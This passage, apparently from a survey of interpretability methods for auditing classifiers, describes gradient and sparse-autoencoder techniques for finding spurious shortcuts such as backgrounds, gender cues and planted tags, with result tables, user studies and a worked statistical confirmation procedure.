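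Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) combine NMF with gradients in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* to find spurious concepts in a trained image classifier. They assume that spurious features cause most of the classifier's mistakes. For example, a landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably appears without a land background, and a waterbird mistaken for a landbird probably appears with one.

For each class, the method takes six steps:

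1. Collect the audit images that the classifier assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and use NMF to extract a set of concepts from the patches' activations.
2. Collect the false negatives (images of the class that the classifier assigned elsewhere) and the false positives (images of other classes that it assigned to this one).
3. For each of these images, compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activations, and take one step that makes the correct answer more likely: a′ = a − d × ∇L. Set any negative results to zero. The model's weights stay the same.
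4. Work out which concepts are active, meaning present in a positive amount, before and after the step.
5. For each concept, calculate the share of false negatives in which it is active after the step minus the share before. For false positives, calculate the share before minus the share after.
6. Average the two numbers. A concept with a score above 0.55 is a suspect.

Here is an invented example for the class "landbird", with 40 false negatives and 50 false positives:

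| Concept | Active in false negatives, before → after | Added | Active in false positives, before → after | Removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 8 → 40 | 32/40 = 0.80 | 45 → 0 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Short beak | 30 → 40 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 15 → 0 | 15/50 = 0.30 | 0.275 |

A short beak and vegetation both support the answer "landbird". Most of the misclassified landbirds already had a visible short beak, so the gradient step seldom added one, but it added vegetation to most of them.

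#### What the gradient contributes

The example has all-or-nothing counts after the step for a reason. Vitry and colleagues use the last ReLU layer, and everything after that is linear. With two classes, the step then simplifies to

a′ = a + d × (1 − p) × (v₁ − v₂),

where p is the predicted probability of the true class, and v₁ and v₂ are the last layer's weights for the true class and the other one. They set d to 20,000. A misclassified image has p below 0.5, so the step adds at least 10,000 times the difference in weights, which should swamp the original activations. Almost the same concepts will therefore be active after the step in every image with the same true class.

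For a concept that the step always adds to false negatives and always removes from false positives, the score becomes

½ × (1 + share of false positives with the concept − share of false negatives with it).

For vegetation, this is ½ × (1 + 0.90 − 0.20) = 0.85, as before. To reach a threshold of 0.55, the concept must be at least 10 percentage points more common among the false positives than among the false negatives. The gradient mainly shows which class a concept supports, and the rest of the score comes from counting concepts in the errors. This fits Vitry and colleagues' finding that larger steps made the score more reliable up to a point, after which step size made no difference.

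### What happened when the flagged concepts were suppressed

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 for CelebA, with ten concepts per class. To suppress a concept, they subtracted its contribution from the activations and rescaled the result to its original length. As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. They also used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit has its own colour 95% of the time. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

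| Dataset | Original model | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA hair colour | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with the same correlation | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, audit set without it | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |

The gain of 17.9 points on Waterbirds is good evidence that the flagged concepts matter to the shortcut. Their patches also made sense, as an automatic labelling program described the main concept for landbirds with words such as "bamboo" and the main one for waterbirds with "wave" and "sea". On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.4 points, but the advantage over random suppression is uncertain because the results of random suppression varied so much (±17.9 points).

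On Colored MNIST, suppression lowered accuracy on the worst group, although random suppression lowered it more. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share directions in this small network, so removing one also removes some of the other. If so, a drop in accuracy after suppressing a concept doesn't show that the concept was genuine.

When used as a repair, suppression left worst-group accuracy far below what Chakraborty and colleagues reached by retraining the last layer of other networks. But suppression requires no training, so it is a quick way to test a suspect concept.

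Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 after comparing the scores on Waterbirds with the proportion of background in each concept's patches. This comparison required outlines of the birds, so the choice of threshold was supervised. They reused the settings on CelebA without adjusting them, which makes CelebA the fairer test.

#### The weak match with gender

To check whether the flagged concepts were the known spurious features, the researchers correlated each concept's presence with the background or gender labels. They used a coefficient that is 0 for unrelated yes-or-no quantities and 1 for identical ones, and ignored its sign. These are the averages over the statistically significant pairs:

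| Dataset | Flagged concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.163 | 0.124 |

The match on CelebA is poor, with no concept having a correlation above 0.4. Vitry and colleagues think that small patches cannot capture gender as a single concept, but that the flagged concepts capture local signs of it, such as lips, eye make-up and hair length. This would explain why suppressing those concepts helped blond men.

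Another flagged concept responds to patches of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that it may represent long hair rather than the colour, because the two appear in the same patches. But blond hair is what this classifier should use, and an auditor looking at the patches could not tell which property the model had learned. NMF therefore seems to solve only part of the problem of features that have no fixed position. It handles vegetation, which can appear anywhere but fits in a patch, much better than it handles gender.

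### When errors have other causes

The score requires class labels to identify errors, and enough of those errors must come from the spurious feature. Vitry and colleagues took their audit images from the validation sets and describe the one for Waterbirds as biased. But in the standard validation set, whose counts *SAGE* (2026) lists, half the birds in each class are on the unusual background, 599 of 1,199 in total. An audit set of that size with the training correlation of 95% would have only about 60 birds on the unusual background, and the classifier would get some of those right. On Colored MNIST, Vitry and colleagues found that the score was less reliable when the audit set had the same correlation as the training data.

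The assumption that errors come from spurious features can also be wrong. Suppose that in many of the misclassified landbirds a branch hides the beak, so that "short beak" is active in only 8 of the 40 false negatives. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 waterbirds in the false positives have unusually short beaks. The score for "short beak" is then

½ × (32/40 + 30/50) = 0.70,

which is well above the threshold, although the beak is genuine evidence. The method cannot distinguish a missing spurious feature from missing genuine evidence, because both raise the score in the same way.

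Vitry and colleagues have data that test this. They trained networks on digits whose colours were unrelated to the label, so there was no colour shortcut to find. The method still flagged an average of 1.4 concepts when the audit set had a colour correlation and 2.1 when it did not, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 for networks trained on correlated colours. The concepts flagged in the networks without a shortcut had almost no correlation with colour. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with the correlated audit set and to 75.5% with the uncorrelated one, so at least some of them were probably not spurious.

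No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have avoided the false alarms. But it would also miss some real shortcuts, and an auditor cannot choose the right threshold from the scores alone.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), which uses sparse autoencoders and lets a person judge which concepts are spurious. Unlike the gradient-probe score, SHIFT works even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the audit set.

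They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, and no statistic of those texts and labels could show which of the two was intended. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then applied SHIFT:

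1. Estimate how much each sparse feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers.
2. Look at each of the most important features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

For step 1, let m be the loss, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its value f is set to zero. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so the simplest version estimates it from the gradient:

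effect ≈ (0 − f) × ∂m/∂f.

For example, if f is 2 and the derivative is −0.15, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.3, so the feature supports the correct answer. This estimate is again gradient times input, but with the sign flipped. Marks and colleagues found that it was accurate for most features but too small in the earliest layers, so they used a version of IG with ten steps between zero and the feature's actual value. They summed each feature's effects over the tokens in each biography, then averaged the sums across biographies.

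This left 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers read passages where it was most active, drawn from a large text collection, and looked at which words became more or less likely when it was removed. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including ones that promote words associated with women.

They measured the results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

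| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The person's judgement worked at least as well as gender labels for choosing what to remove. Sparse features worked much better than neurons, the model's individual activations. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

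However, the people who judged the features had set up the experiment, so they already knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55. The classifier's predictions also depended on parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which nobody can inspect for spurious content.

#### Whether the test was too easy

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the experiment provides little evidence about whether sparse features are needed. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where each feature can respond only to particular tokens. Removing only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for removing only the other 45.

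The author then deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier, without using an autoencoder. It scored 93.7%, and 89.2% in the worst group, about as well as SHIFT with retraining. (This used an earlier layer of Pythia. With the layer from the original experiment, accuracy was 86.5%.)

Somebody has to know about the gender shortcut before deleting gendered words, whereas SHIFT can reveal it. But a ranked list of words could also reveal it, as Wang and colleagues' pipeline did with biographies of surgeons and physicians. Sparse features would be more useful for a shortcut that no list of words reveals, such as a style of writing, but the Bias in Bios experiment does not test that.

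### Later tests of sparse features

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with two and nine billion parameters. They also tested CircuitLasso, an alternative to step 1 that uses no gradients. It fits a linear model that predicts the target from the sparse features, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero, and a person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients. These are the worst-group accuracies:

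| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

SHIFT also worked on the two larger models. Switching off the features raised worst-group accuracy by about 40 points on one and 45 on the other, and retraining then brought it above 90% on both. The size of the gain from retraining suggests that switching off the features had also damaged some of the genuine evidence.

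CircuitLasso matched SHIFT and was much faster, taking 107 seconds instead of 908 on the largest model, not counting the time a person spends interpreting features. So gradients are not essential here. They may matter more elsewhere, because this kind of regression finds features that predict the target, and the model may not use all of them.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) made a more direct comparison between choosing features by attribution and by correlation. It switched off the chosen features in the larger Gemma model to try to reduce demographic stereotypes. Switching off features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better, and switching off those chosen by attribution increased the overall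 bias. A high attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee that switching off a feature will reduce the bias.

Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) measures how much of the possible improvement the removal achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

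For the Pythia experiment, this score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same kind of test, and both add a dataset of Amazon reviews. A program uses labels for the spurious feature to choose the autoencoder features, so a high score shows that an autoencoder has separated the two concepts, but not that an auditor would have noticed the spurious one. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised in rare concepts raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by a further 1.7%.

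The results on images are less encouraging. Joseph and colleagues used labels to find the sparse features in CLIP that were more active when the spurious attribute was present, and set them to zero. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they allowed the other groups to lose up to four points. On a version of CelebA where the task is to recognise gender and the spurious feature is blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. They used no gradients, so this doesn't test attribution. But removing the features helped little even though the spurious attribute was known, so an auditor can't expect a large improvement to confirm a correct suspicion.

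Sparse autoencoders may also fail to find the concepts that a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. If real models are similar, a shortcut could easily be missing from the list the auditor inspects, or spread over several features with small scores.

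Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team gave fundamental research on the autoencoders a lower priority partly because of this result. The result matters less for an auditor, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept, and an auditor who had those would already know what to look for.

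## Whether an auditor can find a shortcut that nobody has named

Researchers who test attribution methods usually know which shortcut to look for, so they can pick images that contain it and recognise it when a map highlights it. The engineer with the knee X-rays doesn't know, so she can do neither. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiments around her situation and concluded that a user can confirm a visible shortcut she already suspects by looking at attribution maps, but can't reliably find one she doesn't suspect. Some of their results support a less pessimistic answer.

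### Planting tags, stripes and blur

The experiments covered three tasks: assigning an X-ray of a child's hand to one of five stages of development, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray on a five-point scale, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The researchers trained ResNet-50 models and a small six-layer network. To create a shortcut, they gave the training images of a single class either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those from the pre-puberty class had the tag.

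They used a "spurious score" to check whether a model relied on the feature. They added the feature to images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes. The score is the fraction of these images that the model then moved to the class with the shortcut. If adding the tag moves 900 of 1,000 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. This test changes the input directly, so it doesn't depend on any attribution method.

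The researchers trained five models for each condition, each from different random starting weights. They applied four gradient methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU.

### What the maps looked like

To compare two attribution maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treat scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

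- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's map of an image that contains the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious model's map of an image without the feature with a normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's map then looks normal.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the feature. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to rely on the feature. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

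Here are the scores for the hospital tag. Each cell gives the results for hands, knees and dogs, in that order:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |
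| False alarm | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

The first row suggests that the methods highlight a visible tag when a model relies on it. For the blurred background, the same measure gave only 0.13–0.35. (Another table in the appendix gives 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on blurred hand X-rays, and Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

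The first row is much less impressive given the last, where normal models, which ignored the tag, produced maps that matched the ideal map almost as well. For input gradients on dogs, the normal models scored higher than the spurious ones, 0.76 against 0.71. The largest gap in favour of the spurious models was 0.21, for IG on hands. These results agree with Clark and colleagues' finding that a watermark receives high scores whether or not the network uses it.

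#### The cause-for-concern scores

The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's situation, in which none of the images she inspects contains the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag. But that conclusion fits only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64–0.75. The other three methods scored 0.32–0.42, with seven of their nine scores in the weak band and two just above it. So the maps of spurious and normal models did differ, even on images without the tag.

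The difference between the maps does not show that an auditor could have noticed the shortcut. Two normal models with different starting weights might also produce maps that are only weakly similar. The researchers do not report that comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. The engineer also has only one model, so she cannot compare its maps with those of a normal one.

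### TCAV and concepts that somebody has to name

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. It works like this:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag.
2. Record the model's activations for these images and for others at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points towards the concept.
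3. For an image x, compute ∇F · v, where ∇F is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations. This shows how fast the logit rises as the activations move towards the concept.
4. Summarise the result over many images, and repeat the procedure with freshly trained linear classifiers to make sure that it isn't an accident.

The third step computes the same derivative as the gradient-based concept methods, but here the direction comes from labelled examples. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The researchers used 325 images for each concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times.

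TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. The scores for the anatomical concepts alone did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. The researchers take this as evidence that a shortcut does not affect the scores of other concepts, but a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference.

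ACE, an extension of TCAV, tries to avoid the need for names by cutting images into segments and treating clusters of similar segments as concepts. It can find only concepts that the segmentation isolates. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The study with 200 participants

The researchers then asked 200 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or, in the control group, only the model's predictions. Some knew that the model might rely on a spurious feature, while the others were "blinded", meaning that nobody had told them. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These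 are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rated the spurious model below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the methods worked for users who did not know about possible shortcuts.

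This sets a high bar, because it tests whether people rejected the model outright. Blinded SmoothGrad users gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. They still gave the normal model a 4, so the maps seem to have made them somewhat more doubtful of the spurious model in particular. Participants who saw the training images also gave the spurious model a 3, but they gave the normal model a 3 as well, so they may just have become more sceptical in general.

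A one-point difference is still weak evidence. In the control group that knew about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 for the normal model and 4 for the spurious one, although those participants had no explanations to mislead them. Medians on a five-point scale can evidently move by a point for other reasons. A slightly lower rating also doesn't show that an engineer has found the hospital tag.

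#### Later user studies

More recent studies give little reason to expect better results from people who look at heatmaps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and contained no information about the classifier, and they predicted less well than people who saw no maps. This matters for audits because real attribution maps also tend to highlight conspicuous features, as the watermark experiments showed.

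The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The study measured diagnosis rather than the detection of shortcuts, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an auditor can find one.

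In other studies, participants learn beforehand what to look for. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read instructions that explain shortcuts with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, and then mark concepts that seem irrelevant. Such a study can show whether people judge the listed concepts well, but not whether they would have suspected a shortcut without the explanation.

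### Whether the maps contain information that people miss

People may fail because the maps contain no evidence of the shortcut, or because the evidence is there but hard to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human viewer with a trained classifier. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Plant a shortcut in one class of a dataset and train 100 models that rely on it. Train another 100 models on clean data.
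2. Compute attribution maps for 70 models of each kind, and train a second classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model produced it.
3. Test this classifier on new images and on maps from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing, so it has found nothing in the maps that reveals the shortcut. The measure comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

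loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. D is 0 if spurious and clean models produce maps with the same distribution, and 1 if their maps never overlap. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for the equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They used two collections of computer-generated pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured objects in a room). The planted feature was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or faint noise over the whole image. These are the scores for IG maps:

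| Dataset and feature | All images | Class with the shortcut, feature absent | Other classes, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The classifier could usually identify a spurious model even from the attribution map of an image that did not contain the feature. On 3dshapes it was almost always right, including for classes that had nothing to do with the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps, though they did not test this with participants.

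They also computed the cause-for-concern measure for the same IG maps. On 3dshapes it was 0.81–0.85, a high similarity that should have meant the maps were useless. SSIM evidently misses differences that a classifier can use. In another test, heatmaps of random noise scored 0.996 on this measure, although Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score close to 0. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently, because SSIM includes constants that push the score towards 1 when the values in both images are small. The bands of "weak" and "high" similarity therefore don't apply across studies, and the cause-for-concern scores don't establish whether an unknown shortcut is detectable.

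However, the classifier had a great advantage over an auditor because it was trained on 70 models that relied on exactly the shortcut it had to detect. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each feature, so their results do not show whether a classifier trained on models that rely on squares would detect one that relies on a stripe. An auditor could build such a collection of models only for a shortcut she could already describe, and she could test for that shortcut much more easily by adding it to some images and checking whether the predictions change.

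### When no inspected image contains the shortcut

A set of maps can show no sign of a shortcut just because the images don't contain it. Delzer and Bender warn that an auditor who doesn't know how common a spurious feature is may need to inspect many maps. If the feature is in 2% of the images, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no examples is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The auditor needs 149 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The watermark on ImageNet's carton images is absent from the validation set, so she could not have found it by inspecting maps of validation images, however many she used.

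A model can only learn a shortcut from its training data, so an auditor who has that data can look for it there. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use a two-step method that starts from one test image and looks for the parts of training images that influenced its prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already applied the same idea to text.

The first is to find the influential training images. Let L be the loss and θ the model's weights. The influence of a training image on a test image is

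S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train)),

where both gradients are with respect to θ and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If S is close to 1, a training step that reduces the loss on one image also reduces it on the other. If S is negative, learning from the training image makes the prediction on the test image worse.

The second step is to differentiate S with respect to the pixels of the training image. This gives an attribution map that shows which pixels affect the image's influence. Bacha and George smooth this map with SmoothGrad.

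In their main demonstration, they added a red square to the training images of sheep and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no square, and the model often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, they first used Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. It highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square to highlight. But the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

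This is the case that the cause-for-concern measure describes, and the method found the shortcut without anyone having to guess what it was, but it is a single example. A larger experiment used small photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of training images of dogs that had a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the highest-scoring training pixels lay inside it. The test images were ships with the same patch added, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when the test image lacks the shortcut.

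Bacha and George also checked that the highlighted pixels matter. For 1,000 pairs of images, they kept only some of the influential image's pixels, took one training step on the reduced image, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 with the top 10% of pixels, compared with 0.083 with a random 10%. The advantage was statistically significant for every share they tried up to 60%.

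This method requires the training data, which the engineer may not have. She also needs suitable images to start from. Misclassified images are a natural choice, but the audit set then has to include some that the model misclassifies because of the shortcut. If every sheep in the audit set has a red square, the model will make few mistakes. An ordinary attribution map could then show the square, but she would have to recognise it as a problem.

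### Whether high scores on the background mean poor generalisation

An auditor with no named shortcut to look for might rely on a general rule, such as distrusting any model whose maps highlight something other than the object. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed this rule but came to doubt it.

One study trained ResNet-18 networks on data with a shortcut and tried several ways of making them use only a region that contains the real evidence. If attribution maps reveal poor generalisation, a repair that improves accuracy on new data should also move the high attribution scores into that region. This happened on simple synthetic images in which the network had to count crosses and a small box in one corner gave away the answer.

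They then used two X-ray tasks. The first was to recognise an enlarged heart, and 90% of the ill patients in the training data came from one of two image collections. The second was to recognise pneumonia, and 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed each correlation. The table shows AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, and the overlap between the region and the pixels with the largest input gradients, where 1 is a perfect match.

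| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Make activations similar with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

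For pneumonia, the repair that improved accuracy most slightly reduced the overlap. Penalising gradients outside the region gave the best overlap of the three repairs, but the resulting network did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues conclude that maps are a misleading guide to generalisation, and suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image.

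The first and last rows are more relevant to an auditor, because they compare networks that differ only in whether the training data contained the shortcut. In both tasks, the network trained with the shortcut had the lower overlap, as expected (0.40 against 0.48 and 0.10 against 0.17). The test data also differed, since the last row's had no correlation either way. But an auditor has no standard for comparison, because a network with a shortcut had an overlap of 0.40 in one task, while a network without one had an overlap of 0.17 in the other.

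Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, that the reversals were extreme, and that part of a shortcut may lie inside the region. For the heart task, the region was just a circle that left out the edges of the picture.

#### Backgrounds that help

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, found other reasons for high scores on the background. They generated 541,200 pictures of German traffic signs in 82 classes. In half of the datasets, each sign appeared where traffic regulations make it likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the other half, the backgrounds were random. They then measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign.

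Networks trained with realistic surroundings usually gave the background a little more weight. For one modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, and signs seen from the front, the sign's share of the SHAP scores was 63.3% with realistic surroundings and 65.9% with random ones. The range of shapes had a larger effect. When the researchers trained networks on only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the sign's share rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. They suggest that a network has to look at the edge between sign and background to recognise a shape, which is a perfectly good thing to do. (These networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, which may explain some of the change.)

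Using the background also did little harm. Networks trained with realistic surroundings were consistently more accurate on test images with realistic surroundings, and usually slightly less accurate on those with random ones. But nearly all the scores were above 99%, and the differences were mostly a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the task was probably too easy to show what happens when a network needs the background.

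*Noise or Signal* (2020), an earlier study of ImageNet photographs, also found that more accurate models were better at exploiting backgrounds but coped better when the background changed. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes image models ignore backgrounds, and warns that the method may reduce performance on tasks where the surroundings are a vital clue.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It trains a classifier so that its attribution maps match regions that a second component has learned to treat as relevant. The classifier reached 96.6% accuracy when trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, compared with 91.9% for the best alternative. The training changes the classifier as well as its maps, though, so the result does not show that an auditor could predict a finished model's accuracy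 from its maps.

Background scores are more useful for deciding which images to look at first. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) ranked images by how much more attribution fell on the object than on its surroundings, then examined the lowest-ranked images. These images showed that models used water and coasts to classify ships, and twigs and branches to classify birds. Nobody had to name these features beforehand, but the ranking required an outline of the object in every image.

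## Confirming that a flagged feature is used and is spurious

A flagged feature can be a word, a region of a picture or a concept inside the network. The auditor has to check both that the model relies on the feature and that the feature is spurious. Experiments can establish the first, but the second also requires a judgement about the task.

The check has six steps:

1. Write the feature as a rule that a program can run on any input, such as "the review contains the word 'Freeman'".
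2. Take inputs that have the feature but whose true label is not the one it supports. See whether the model predicts the supported label for them more often than for inputs without the feature.
3. Edit the feature out of a sample of inputs, keep the meaning, and measure the change in the predicted probability.
4. Make a placebo edit of the same size to the same inputs, leaving the feature alone, and subtract its effect.
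5. Correct for the number of features tested.
6. Ask someone who knows the task whether the model should use the feature.

Once the rule exists, a program can run it on every input, which gives the auditor the missing group labels. For images, the auditor often uses an edit instead of a rule, such as covering the hospital tag. If a concept has no clear location in the input, the auditor can suppress it inside the network instead.

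### A worked example

In this invented example, gradient scores have flagged "Freeman" and 19 other words in a sentiment classifier. The classifier labels 30 of 100 negative reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 100 of 1,000 negative reviews without it. This is consistent with the classifier using the name as a shortcut, but reviewers may also write milder negative reviews of films with a famous actor.

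The auditor therefore replaces "Freeman" with a little-known actor's name in 200 other reviews. The probability of "positive" changes by −0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so

t = −0.12 / (0.30 / √200) ≈ −5.7.

If the name had no effect, a value this far from zero would turn up less than once in a million tries. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.16 to −0.08.

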